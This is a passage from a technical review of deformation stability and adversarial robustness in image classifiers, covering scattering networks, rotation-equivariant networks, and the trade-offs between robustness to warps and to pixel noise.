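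### Whether stability causes accuracy

The correlation does not show that lowering R_f would lower the error. Strong designs differ from weak ones in many ways, and a larger training set lowers both R_f and the error.

Petrini and colleagues propose a way in which stability could help. Suppose two training images with different labels lie close to the boundary between classes and differ mostly by a warp. The two images are nearly identical to a network that ignores warps, so its output has to change steeply in the few directions that still distinguish them. This steep change then extends along much of the boundary, including regions with no training data. This would reduce the error and also raise G_f, as observed.

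The correlation could also have a common cause. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, built artificial data in which a class produces high-level features and each of these produces lower-level ones, much as a dog has a head and the head has eyes and ears. Every feature has m interchangeable versions, or synonyms. Blank spaces surround the features, and moving a feature within its blank space, a crude kind of warp, never changes the label. With n classes, L levels and s₀ blanks per feature, a convolutional network needs a number of training examples proportional to

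(s₀ + 1)² · n · mᴸ.

At about that number, the error drops and the network stops responding to both synonym swaps and small movements. Accuracy and stability may therefore appear together because both depend on learning the hierarchy.

A causal test would change a network's stability and keep everything else fixed. The warp penalty of Bietti, Mialon and Mairal comes close to this, and it raised accuracy on small sets of digit images. But their noise penalty raised accuracy almost as much, so high sensitivity to noise is apparently not necessary for good performance, at least on digits.

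*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) compares ordinary training of fully connected networks with "lazy" training, the regime that the neural tangent kernel describes. The networks that learned features responded more to warps and one-pixel shifts than the lazy ones, and here too the less stable networks performed worse. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, concludes that fully connected networks that learn features can overfit, so a kernel method may be the better choice.

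### A low R_f is not a security guarantee

R_f falls when a network responds less to warps, but also when it responds more to noise. Suppose D_f and G_f are both 0.02. If training raises G_f to 0.2 and leaves D_f unchanged, R_f improves from 1 to 0.1, even though the network is no more stable to warps and much less stable to noise.

Real networks show part of this pattern. Petrini and colleagues tested two strong architectures and found that larger training sets always raised G_f, while D_f rose or fell depending on the architecture and dataset. The more accurate architectures were more sensitive to noise.

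D_f measures sensitivity to random warps, so even a low value is weak evidence of robustness to warps chosen by an attacker. A network can be accurate under most random warps and still fail under the worst one, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts.

### How networks learn to ignore position

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, distinguish two mechanisms for this stability. Spatial pooling averages a feature over neighbouring positions. Channel pooling combines filters that are transformed copies of each other, such as edge detectors at two angles. A network can learn either one without a dedicated pooling layer. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with nine equal weights computes a spatial average.

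Randomly shuffling the connections between the channels of successive layers, while leaving each filter unchanged, destroys channel pooling but not spatial pooling, so the two effects can be separated. In trained VGG networks, R_f normally falls from layer to layer. After shuffling it still fell, but by less, so the networks use both mechanisms. In an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 also became smoother during training, and therefore closer to averages, which is consistent with spatial pooling. On ImageNet, this happened in every layer except the first.

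*Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) found that networks with max-pooling layers start out less sensitive to warps than networks without them. Training makes the pooling networks more sensitive, and the two kinds end up with very similar stability throughout their layers.

Spatial pooling can also explain the growing sensitivity to noise. Tomasini and colleagues studied a simple task with two bright pixels on an empty row, where the label depends on whether both are in the same block. Suppose each value in a layer sums a separate window of A pixels. Moving a bright pixel by one place changes the layer only if the pixel crosses the edge of a window, which happens with probability proportional to 1/A, so D_f is also proportional to 1/A.

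Noise behaves differently because of the ReLU. The sum of 100 independent noise values of size 1 is typically about 10, since positive and negative values partly cancel. If a ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, nothing cancels and the sum is about 40. In general the sum grows like A, so its square grows like A². There are 1/A as many windows, which makes G_f proportional to A. Hence

R_f ∝ (1/A) / A = 1/A².

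With separate windows, increasing the window size from 2 to 16 pixels lowers D_f by a factor of 8, raises G_f by a factor of 8, and lowers R_f by a factor of 64. With overlapping windows, D_f falls as 1/A² and R_f as 1/A³. Measurements on networks trained for these tasks matched the predictions. Without the ReLU, G_f would stay constant for separate windows, so part of the noise sensitivity may be a side effect of the ReLU rather than a requirement for stability to warps.

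### Max pooling and the wavelet modulus

Scattering networks remove the exact position of an oscillation by taking a modulus, while many trained networks take the maximum over a small window. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* whether the two operations give similar results. The comparison makes sense because many first-layer filters in trained networks resemble the real part of a Gabor filter, which is a wave multiplied by a smooth envelope.

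The response of such a filter at one position is roughly a · cos(θ), where a is the modulus and the phase θ changes with position. The maximum over the window is close to a if the window includes a sample where the cosine is near 1, which depends on the filter and the sample spacing. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, keeps every fourth position. For a horizontal wave 12 pixels long, neighbouring samples are 120° apart in phase, so the largest of three consecutive samples is always between a/2 and a. For a wave 8 pixels long, neighbouring samples are 180° apart, so their values are a · cos(θ) and its negative, and a small shift can move the maximum anywhere between 0 and a.

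Leterme and colleagues prove that max pooling approximates the modulus for filters with certain frequencies and orientations. In tests with a fixed set of wavelet-like filters, the outputs closest to the modulus were also the most stable to shifts. These results do not extend to all filters or to general warps.

### Measurements on Infinite MNIST

In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal also measured the stability of their kernel representation. They used Infinite MNIST, a collection of MNIST digits with small random shifts and deformations, and a kernel with two layers. Starting from an image x of a 5, they computed the average of

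‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

over sets of 20 images x′. A factor α, from 0.01 to 3, scaled the deformation.

The distance grew almost in proportion to α. Adding shifts increased the distance, but by less when the last layer pooled more strongly, as the shift term of Theorem 7 predicts. Among patches 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, larger patches could make the representation less stable. Other handwritten 5s were farther from x than its deformed copies were, and different digits were farther still.

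The proportional growth is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. Bietti and Mairal subtracted α τ(u) · ∇x(u) from the image instead of moving the pixels. This is the usual approximation for small displacements, but it makes the pixel change exactly proportional to α, so raw pixels would show the same growth. The results for pooling and patch size are more informative, though they come from a small network and simple images. Bietti and Mairal also did not compare the deformations with noise of equal norm, so the experiment does not give a value of R_f.

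### Transformers and large pretrained models

The relation between R_f and test error is untested on large pretrained models and on vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. Related measurements exist, but each lacks something needed to compute R_f.

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the outputs of hundreds of pretrained image classifiers change as an image just begins to shift. The outputs of more accurate models tended to change less, whatever the architecture, and those of transformers often changed less than those of convolutional networks. Much of the remaining change came from aliasing, including aliasing caused by pointwise activation functions. But a shift has ∇τ = 0, so it does not test the stretching and bending in the warps of Petrini and colleagues.

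In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) object that this method requires assuming how hidden features transform. For rotations, it produced errors even in networks with exact equivariance built in. They instead compare the pattern of similarities among images before and after a transformation, and find that training on transformed images usually makes the two patterns more alike. Their image tests focus on rotations by multiples of 90°.

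*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest data on smooth warps. Liu and colleagues applied elastic distortion and Gaussian noise, among other changes, to ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 68.4% to 63.5% under distortion and 66.0% under noise. The accuracy of one based on DINOv2 fell from 86.6% to 85.0% under distortion and 85.7% under noise. The features of CLIP's transformer versions moved less than those of its convolutional versions under every change tested. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. Liu and colleagues did not match the norms of the distortion and the noise, so accuracy may have fallen more under distortion only because the distortion changed the pixels more.

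## Attack tests of scattering and equivariant networks

Mallat's theorem limits how far even the most harmful warp can move a scattering network's features. Only attack experiments can show whether this limit makes a classifier harder to fool, and few have been run. Most experiments with scattering networks measure accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Digits and textures

The image network of Bruna and Mallat stops after two layers of wavelets. With J scales and K orientations, it computes

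1 + JK + K² · J(J − 1)/2

features at each position. They are the blurred image, one feature for each wavelet, and one for each path of two wavelets along which the frequency falls. Two scales and eight orientations give 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 features. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, use this version, with 81 features for grey images and 3 × 81 = 243 for colour. A CIFAR-10 image then has 8 × 8 positions, so its 3,072 pixel values become 15,552 features. Bruna and Mallat themselves used six orientations. For digits they chose three scales, which gives 127 features at each of 16 positions.

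One of their classifiers relies directly on stability. If small warps move the features almost linearly, the warped copies of a digit lie near a flat surface in feature space. For each class, the classifier finds the average feature vector and the directions in which the training images vary most, which together define such a surface. It assigns a new image to the class whose surface is nearest. The table compares this classifier's error rate on MNIST with that of a convolutional network that learns its filters.

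| Training digits | Pixels | Fourier modulus | Scattering, one layer | Scattering, two layers | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.5 | 7.35 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 7.18 |
| 5,000 | 4.9 | 2.34 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 1.52 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 1.80 | 1.34 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

Trained on all 60,000 digits, a more flexible classifier (a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel) lowered the scattering error to 0.43%, a record at the time for training without added deformations.

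The Fourier column is the most relevant to stability. Bruna and Mallat computed the Fourier modulus in 8-pixel windows, so it tolerates small shifts much as scattering does, but warps still disturb its high frequencies. Replacing it with one layer of scattering removed between a fifth and a third of the errors in the table. We would expect this if stability to warps helps, though the two sets of features also differ in other ways.

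When Bruna and Mallat randomly rotated the training and test digits, the error rose from 0.8% to 3.3%. Random rescaling by factors between 0.71 and 1.41 raised it only to 1%. This fits the theory, since plain scattering features are stable to small rotations but not invariant to large ones.

For textures, Bruna and Mallat used photographs of 61 materials under changing light and viewpoint. The flat-surface classifier's error rate was 17% on raw pixels, 1% on the Fourier spectrum, 0.5% on one layer of scattering and 0.2% on two. The lowest error rate they cite from earlier work is 1%. This result is weaker evidence about warps, because they attribute the gain to features that vary less between samples of the same texture and to a second layer that separates textures with the same Fourier spectrum.

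None of these tests used images chosen to cause errors, and neither did *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), which adjusts the wavelets to the data. It measures how far the features of chest X-rays move under a fixed list of shifts, rotations, rescalings, shears and two smooth warps, at increasing strengths, but does not search for the warp that moves them most.

### Trained layers on top

Scattering features alone do poorly on varied photographs. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) report that a linear classifier on these features gets 17.4% of ImageNet pictures right. They therefore replaced only the first layers of a network with scattering and trained the rest. A hybrid with ten trained layers reached 68.7% on ImageNet, against 68.9% for an ordinary 18-layer network of similar size. On CIFAR-10 the hybrid reached 93.1%,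 against 96.0% for the best ordinary network in the comparison.

The fixed layers helped when there was little training data. With 500 CIFAR-10 training images, the hybrid scored 54.7% and a comparable ordinary network scored 46.5%. People still use scattering for this reason. In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) propose it as a simple baseline for estimating uncertainty in fields such as medical imaging, where data are scarce and new images may come from a different hospital.

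In a small adversarial test, Oyallon and colleagues also attacked the linear ImageNet classifier by changing each pixel value by the same small amount, in the direction that favours a chosen wrong label. In their example, the predicted label changes from tiger cat to "magnetic compass". They give no success rate, but they rightly conclude that nonexpansive features are not enough if the classifier on top is linear. They suggest that a nonlinear classifier designed to resist noise might do better.

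### Su and Kempe's noise attacks

*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) reports a larger test. An earlier group had designed a fixed first layer from recordings of macaque visual cortex, added random noise to imitate real neurons, and reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. Su and Kempe found that those tests had used a sixteenth of the standard perturbation budget. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 at the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tried replacing the macaque layer with the 243-channel scattering transform.

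Two small convolutional layers and a linear classifier follow the scattering transform. Some of the networks add fresh Gaussian noise to the scattering features each time they process an image. PGD took 20 steps, and against these noisy networks it averaged ten gradients at each step. Su and Kempe used the version of AutoAttack meant for random networks, which also averages gradients. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

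| Network | Original images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scattering, noise of 0.15 | 50.83 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
| Macaque layer with its own noise | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| Random filters, no noise | 68.66 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Random filters, noise that grows with the feature | 69.67 | 0.03 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary small network, adversarial training | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

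Without noise, the scattering network has no robustness. The proof that scattering is nonexpansive still holds, but it only limits how far the features can move, which is about 1.7 at this budget. If the classifier is linear with weights w, its score can still change by up to 1.7 · ‖w‖, and the scattering transform does not limit ‖w‖. Trained convolutional layers can amplify a change in the same way. Raw pixels are also nonexpansive features, and using them does not make a classifier robust.

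Nonexpansiveness even has a drawback, because it keeps the network from amplifying differences between classes as well as noise. Bruna and Mallat note that widening the averaging window can only bring the features of two images closer together. A classifier needs large weights to separate nearby feature vectors.

Some useful features also have very little energy. For a network with two scales, Bruna and Mallat found that the blurred image holds 87.56% of the energy of an average photograph and the second layer 0.35%. If 64 features share that 0.35% equally, each has about 1/16,000 of the energy of the blurred image. Putting these features on the same scale as the blurred image multiplies each one, and any noise in it, by about 126 relative to that image. Classifiers benefit from this kind of rescaling, but the rescaled features are no longer nonexpansive. When Tramèr and Boneh gave every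 CIFAR-10 feature the same variance, the accuracy of a linear classifier after 20 passes through the training data rose from 58.0% to 70.7%.

The noisy scattering network's true accuracy under attack is at most 24.03%, its score under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, and it lowers the adversarially trained network's score from 31.49% under PGD to 26.18%. The noisy scattering network instead scores 41.43% under AutoAttack, 15 points above the adversarially trained network, because on at least 17% of the test images PGD found a harmful perturbation and AutoAttack did not.

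Randomness probably explains why AutoAttack was sometimes weaker than PGD. In Su and Kempe's tests, AutoAttack was weaker on all 14 networks with added noise, which used scattering, macaque-like or random filters, and stronger on the three networks without noise. Noise changes the gradient from one evaluation to the next, so an attack may step in a poor direction. The attack may also stop at an image that the network misclassified once by chance and classifies correctly on the next try. Averaging gradients reduces the first problem but may not remove it, and PGD with more than ten samples per step might lower the 24.03% accuracy further.

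On the lower of each network's two attack scores, the scattering network is 24.03% accurate and the adversarially trained network 26.18%. The adversarially trained network is also 7 points more accurate on original images. As Su and Kempe say, scattering with noise beats the macaque layer under both attacks and needs no adversarial training, but it is still far from a competitive defence. Their adversarially trained network has only three convolutional layers, and the best one in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack at the same budget.

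These results all concern additive noise, against which scattering has no theoretical advantage over pixels. Su and Kempe did not test warps, against which it does have one.

### Rotation-equivariant networks under geometric attack

Warp attacks exist for networks with built-in rotations. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three such networks. A G-CNN applies each filter in four orientations, 90° apart, and in mirror image. An H-Net restricts its filters to circular waves, which makes it equivariant to rotations by any angle. An ORN rotates its filters during the convolution.

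The first attack rotated images by up to 10° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. The second was StAdv, the free-form warp attack of Xiao and colleagues, aimed at each wrong label in turn. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on images the network had classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | Rotations and shifts | StAdv |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 3.4% | 80.1% |
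| MNIST, H-Net | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.8% | – |
| ImageNet, ORN | 5.7% | – |

Equivariance helped somewhat against rotations and shifts, except in the H-Net, and barely helped against free-form warps on CIFAR-10. The H-Net did worse than the ordinary network even when the attack used only rotations (4.8% against 1.2%), although it is designed to handle rotations by any angle. The G-CNN's exact symmetry does not explain its gains, since its group does not include 10° rotations.

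These are average success rates, so we can infer little from them about the worst case. Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 combinations of rotation and shift on each image. An average success rate of 3.4% could mean that 3.4% of images fail under every combination and the rest under none. It could also mean that every image fails under 34 of them, in which case a grid search would fool the network on every image.

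The CIFAR-10 figures look suspicious. Dumont and colleagues report that shifts of up to 3 pixels changed the ordinary network's label 88.8% of the time on average. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the worst shift in a grid with the same range lowered accuracy only from 92.6% to 66.2%. The attack's success rate also barely depended on the rotation angle, with a correlation of 0.07, and it was below 20% for every bird picture. Dumont and colleagues conclude that the network had learned stable features for birds, but it may have labelled almost every transformed image a bird, which would give an average success rate close to 90% over ten classes. A mistake in preparing the transformed images or unusual training could produce this pattern. The comparison with the G-CNN on this dataset is therefore weak evidence.

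Dumont and colleagues also tried two noise attacks, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and DeepFool. Both fooled the equivariant networks almost completely in nearly all cases.

### Can equivariance protect against noise?

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. Most of their networks change only the early layers. The "parallel" design sends the image through an ordinary convolution and a rotation-equivariant one side by side, sometimes with a third branch that processes the image at several sizes, and joins the results. The "cascaded" design puts such layers one after another. They also built networks in which every convolution is equivariant to 90° rotations. They did not use adversarial training for any of these networks.

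On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PGD with a budget of 0.01 left an ordinary network with 2.49% accuracy. The parallel design kept 24.72% with the rotation branch, 21.34% with the scale branch and 29.62% with both. At a budget of 0.04, the version with both kept 6.04%. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared a fully equivariant network of ten layers with an ordinary network that had adversarial training:

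| Budget | Attack | Equivariant, ordinary training | Ordinary, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | FGSM | 67.09% | 66.1% |
| 0.03 | PGD | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | FGSM | 60.23% | 57.3% |
| 0.05 | PGD | 37.80% | 42.1% |

A budget of 0.03 is close to 8/255, so 52.37% without adversarial training would be remarkable. The result is open to doubt, though, because the equivariant network does better than its comparison under the one-step attack but worse under the stronger PGD attack, where the gap grows from 1.6 to 4.3 points as the budget rises. This pattern can appear when a network isn't robust but its gradients point an attack in unhelpful directions. AutoAttack would be a natural check because it includes an attack that uses no gradients, but Wang and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD.

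Their other results also do not consistently link robustness to symmetry. The cascaded design has equivariant layers too, but its ten-layer version had almost zero accuracy under PGD at the larger budgets. The parallel design with both branches was the most robust on clean photographs. But on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 0.01, its average accuracy was 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for the version with only the rotation branch.

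The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Wang and colleagues prove that if a network is equivariant and the transformations preserve norms, the gradient of the margin has the same norm at every image in an orbit. This correctly implies that an image and its rotated copy are equally easy to attack. Both can still be easy to attack because, as with invariant kernels, symmetry does not limit how fast the score changes off the orbit. For example, the score sin(1000 · ‖x‖) stays the same when an image is rotated by 90°, but its sign flips each time ‖x‖ changes by 0.0031. The theorem also does not compare equivariant networks with ordinary ones, so it cannot show that equivariance enlarges the margin or lowers the gradient.

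According to a second theorem, the gradient of an equivariant network varies little along the orbit and much more in other directions. Even if that holds, an attacker who can add bounded noise can perturb the image in those other directions. The networks in the experiments use four rotations, so the orbit of an image consists of at most four separate pictures. Such an orbit has no direction along it, and every small perturbation leaves it.

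### CLEVER scores

Wang and colleagues say that their networks have tighter "certified" robustness bounds under CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a 2018 method. CLEVER starts from a valid bound. Let g(x) be the predicted class's margin over some other class, and let L be the largest norm of its gradient within a distance r of x. The margin cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance, so no perturbation smaller than both r and g(x)/L can switch the label to that class.

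L is hard to find because a network's gradient can be large in a small region that nobody has examined. CLEVER estimates L statistically from gradients at sampled points, so its score is an estimate of robustness, not a certificate. For example, if the margin is 1 and the estimate of L is 2, the CLEVER score is 0.5. If the true L is 10, the guaranteed distance is only 0.1, and an attack at a distance of 0.2 may succeed.

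The proof by Wang and colleagues has another gap here, because its last line replaces the largest gradient near the orbit with the gradient at x. For example, the margin g(t) = cos(t), where t is a single number, is symmetric under swapping t and −t. At t = 0 the margin is 1 and the slope is 0, so the formula would guarantee safety at any distance, but the margin reaches zero at t ≈ 1.57. Symmetry makes the gradients at t and −t equal in size, but it doesn't limit the gradients at the points in between.

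### The missing warp attack

No one appears to have published the obvious test of Mallat's theorem, which is to search for the most harmful small warp of an image and see whether a scattering network resists it better than an ordinary network. Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on ordinary convolutional networks, and Dumont and colleagues ran StAdv on equivariant ones.

There is no technical obstacle to running either warp attack on a scattering network. Both need the gradient of the scores with respect to the pixels, which the noise attacks of Oyallon and colleagues and of Su and Kempe already computed through the scattering transform. A fair test would limit ‖∇τ‖∞, the quantity in the theorem, and compare networks with similar accuracy on unwarped images. It should also leave out added noise, which could hamper a warp attack as it hampered AutoAttack.

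The test would need to record how far the features move as well as whether the label changes, because the trained layers could amplify a small movement even when the features satisfy the theorem's bound. The trained layers evidently do this with noise. A search for the warp that moves the features most would be useful even without a classifier, because each warp it found would give a lower bound on the constant C in Mallat's theorem. So far, the only indication of C's size comes from the single wave packet that Mallat rescaled.

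## Whether robustness to warps and to pixel noise conflict

Attack experiments give conflicting results on whether training against noise also protects a network from warps. Such training helped MNIST networks resist ADef, but Engstrom and colleagues found that it made them much easier to fool with rotations and shifts. Later work has examined whether one network can resist both warps and noise, and what it loses by doing so.

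### A reliable pixel that moves

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that the two goals conflict in an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image has d + 1 pixels on a grid. One pixel is informative and the others carry only a trace of the label:

x₀ = y + noise of standard deviation 1/α,

xᵢ = ηy + noise of standard deviation 1, for i = 1, …, d, with η = α/√d.

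A noise attacker can change every pixel by up to 2η, while a spatial attacker can rotate or shift the image slightly. The weak pixels all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them doesn't help the spatial attacker. The attack's only effect is to move x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

For a 32 × 32 grid and α = 2, the noise budget 2η is 0.125. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

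| Classifier | No attack | Noise | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the pixel where x₀ normally is | 97.7% | 96.0% | near 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the 975 pixels x₀ cannot reach | 97.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

Noise barely affects x₀, but it changes the average of every weak pixel from ηy to −ηy. A shift replaces x₀ with a weak pixel whose sign is almost random, and the attacker has 48 to choose from.

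Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh covers all classifiers for this task:

½ · (error under noise + error under shifts) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N).

Guessing gives an error of ½, so for large N no classifier does much better than guessing on average over the two attacks. The last term arises because a classifier can add up all N positions. This sum always includes x₀, but in a large image x₀ contributes a signal of size 1 in noise of size about √N. The theorem gives no constant for this term, so we cannot use it to calculate an exact error rate for N = 49.

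The result holds only if x₀ does not stand out after it moves. If its mean were 10y instead of y, a classifier could find it anywhere by looking for the most extreme pixel. Objects in photographs are patterns of many pixels that move together, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can often find them wherever they move. The weak pixels are also independent of each other, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Tramèr and Boneh write that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

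### What joint training costs

On real images, they found a much milder conflict. Their CIFAR-10 attacks used noise of 4/255, rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on noise was 71.0% accurate against noise, and one trained only on rotations and shifts was about 83% accurate against those. A third network, trained on whichever attack was worse for each image, was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could choose either kind. Without any conflict, it could have reached 71.0%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 83.8% and 91.4%.

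The theorem probably does not explain the CIFAR-10 gap. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotations and shifts leave black areas at the edge of the picture. A program could send images with these areas to the network trained on rotations and shifts, and all other images to the network trained on noise. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would then match that of the two networks, each tested on the attack it was trained on. The jointly trained networks did not learn to do this.

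An attacker can also rotate an image and then add noise. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split one budget between the two, for example using half the rotation range and half the noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, let the attacker use the full budget for both. They trained their networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the largest change in the network's output within the budget. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

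| Trained against | Original images | Noise | Rotations and shifts | Either | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both combined | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
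| A random choice of noise, warp or both | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

Networks trained against the worse of the two attacks were 2.3 points less accurate against noise, and 4.6 points less accurate against rotations and shifts, than networks trained against that attack alone. On MNIST the differences were 0.2 and 2.5 points. Resisting either attack is therefore nearly as easy as resisting noise alone, at least for these training methods. The combined attack is much harder to resist, and the true accuracies under it may be even lower than the table shows. The search picks the worst of 300 rotations and shifts before adding noise, and a different one might have been worse with noise added.

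Rowe and colleagues also prove a theorem about the combined attack in a task much like Tramèr and Boneh's. If x₀ can move to an eighth of the positions and the noise budget is 2η, no linear classifier does better than guessing. The theorem does not cover nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks.

Noise training has an inconsistent effect on robustness to rotations and shifts. Here it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on rotated and shifted images from 25.9% to 18.5%, but Tramèr and Boneh found that it raised accuracy from 5.9% to about 9%, and Engstrom and colleagues also found a small rise.

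### A white dot and a black dot

Building exact shift invariance into a network can also reduce its resistance to noise. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) show this with two training images. Both have d pixels and are grey (value 0) except for one pixel, which is white (+1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. The images are 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a linear classifier can place its boundary 1 away from each.

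Now suppose that the classifier must give all cyclic shifts of an image the same label. Let its weights w have norm 1. The average score over all shifts of x is

(Σwᵢ) · (Σxᵢ) / d.

The gap between the scores of the two classes cannot exceed the gap between these averages. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σwᵢ is at most √d, which it reaches when all weights are equal. Since Σxᵢ is +1 for one image and −1 for the other, the gap is at most 2/√d, and the boundary is at most 1/√d from each image. For a 28 × 28 image, that distance is at most 0.036. Darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by slightly more than 1/784 makes the sum negative, so the classifier labels it "black dot" even though the white dot is still there.

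Singla and colleagues prove that neural tangent kernels behave in the same way. After training on x and −x, the prediction at z is a multiple of K(z, x) − K(z, −x). For the two-layer kernel, changing the sign of x changes the cosine c to −c, and the formula for K gives

K(z, x) − K(z, −x) = 2 z · x.

The boundary is therefore the plane z · x = 0, at a distance of 1 from each image. The convolutional kernel with global averaging averages the inner products over all pairs of patches from z and x, which gives a multiple of (Σzᵢ)(Σxᵢ). This kernel's boundary is therefore the plane Σzᵢ = 0, at a distance of 1/√d from each image. Changing the classification in trained networks of ordinary width also took perturbations of about these sizes.

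But shift invariance alone does not force the boundary so close. A white dot and a black dot in different places are √2 apart, so an invariant classifier could keep its boundary 0.71 away from every shifted copy. One such classifier takes the sign of the sum of the largest and smallest pixel values. Most of the loss of margin comes from combining invariance with a flat boundary.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks were about as accurate on the original images as fully shift-invariant convolutional ones, but resisted PGD noise better, especially at large budgets. A more controlled test on MNIST used 1,000 filters, each as wide as the image, and varied only the padding around the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected, while full padding lets the filters slide over every position. Going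 from no padding to full padding raised the share of digits that kept their label under a random shift from 18% to 98%, but reduced resistance to noise. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than other convolutional networks, but it also differs from them in many other ways.

The harm depends on the data. Singla and colleagues made artificial classes from vectors of length 2,000 and measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. With 50 vectors per class, they found:

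| Training data | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

The shifts of one random vector span all 2,000 dimensions, so invariance greatly raises the effective dimension of the data. A shifted sine wave is a combination of a sine and a cosine already in the data, so invariance leaves the dimension unchanged. On the sine-wave data, the invariant network was more robust than the fully connected one.

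Dimension may matter only because it tends to bring the classes closer together. In a third dataset, all vectors of a class share a common component. As this component grew, the distance to an adversarial example for a fully connected network also grew, until the distances for 50, 100 and 200 vectors per class were almost the same (0.181, 0.181 and 0.170). Singla and colleagues call their conclusions about dimension tentative.

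### Larger rotations and larger noise budgets

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), study random rotations instead of the worst ones. They also prove a trade-off in an artificial task, but here the informative pixel x₀ stays in place, like the centre of a rotating picture. It equals the label with probability p and is wrong otherwise. The other d pixels have means of ±2y/√d in a fixed pattern, which a rotation shifts cyclically. The noise budget in *Can we have it all?* is 4/√d, just enough to reverse these means. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy after a random rotation is at most

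δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 1/2, the two accuracies add up to at most 1. But if p is 0.95, a classifier that reads only the central pixel, x₀, is right 95% of the time under both noise and rotation. The theorem therefore rules out only that both accuracies exceed p, which is a severe limit only when the central pixel is unreliable.

Kamath and colleagues trained a VGG network for CIFAR-10 on random rotations over increasingly wide ranges, and its predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD noise. Networks with built-in rotations by multiples of 90° showed the same pattern. When they trained networks on noise with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the share of predicted labels that stayed the same under a random rotation fell as the budget grew.

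The conflict is smaller when measured by accuracy. The table gives results for the VGG network under noise of 8/255 and under random rotations by any angle.

| Training | Original images | Noise | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Noise on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
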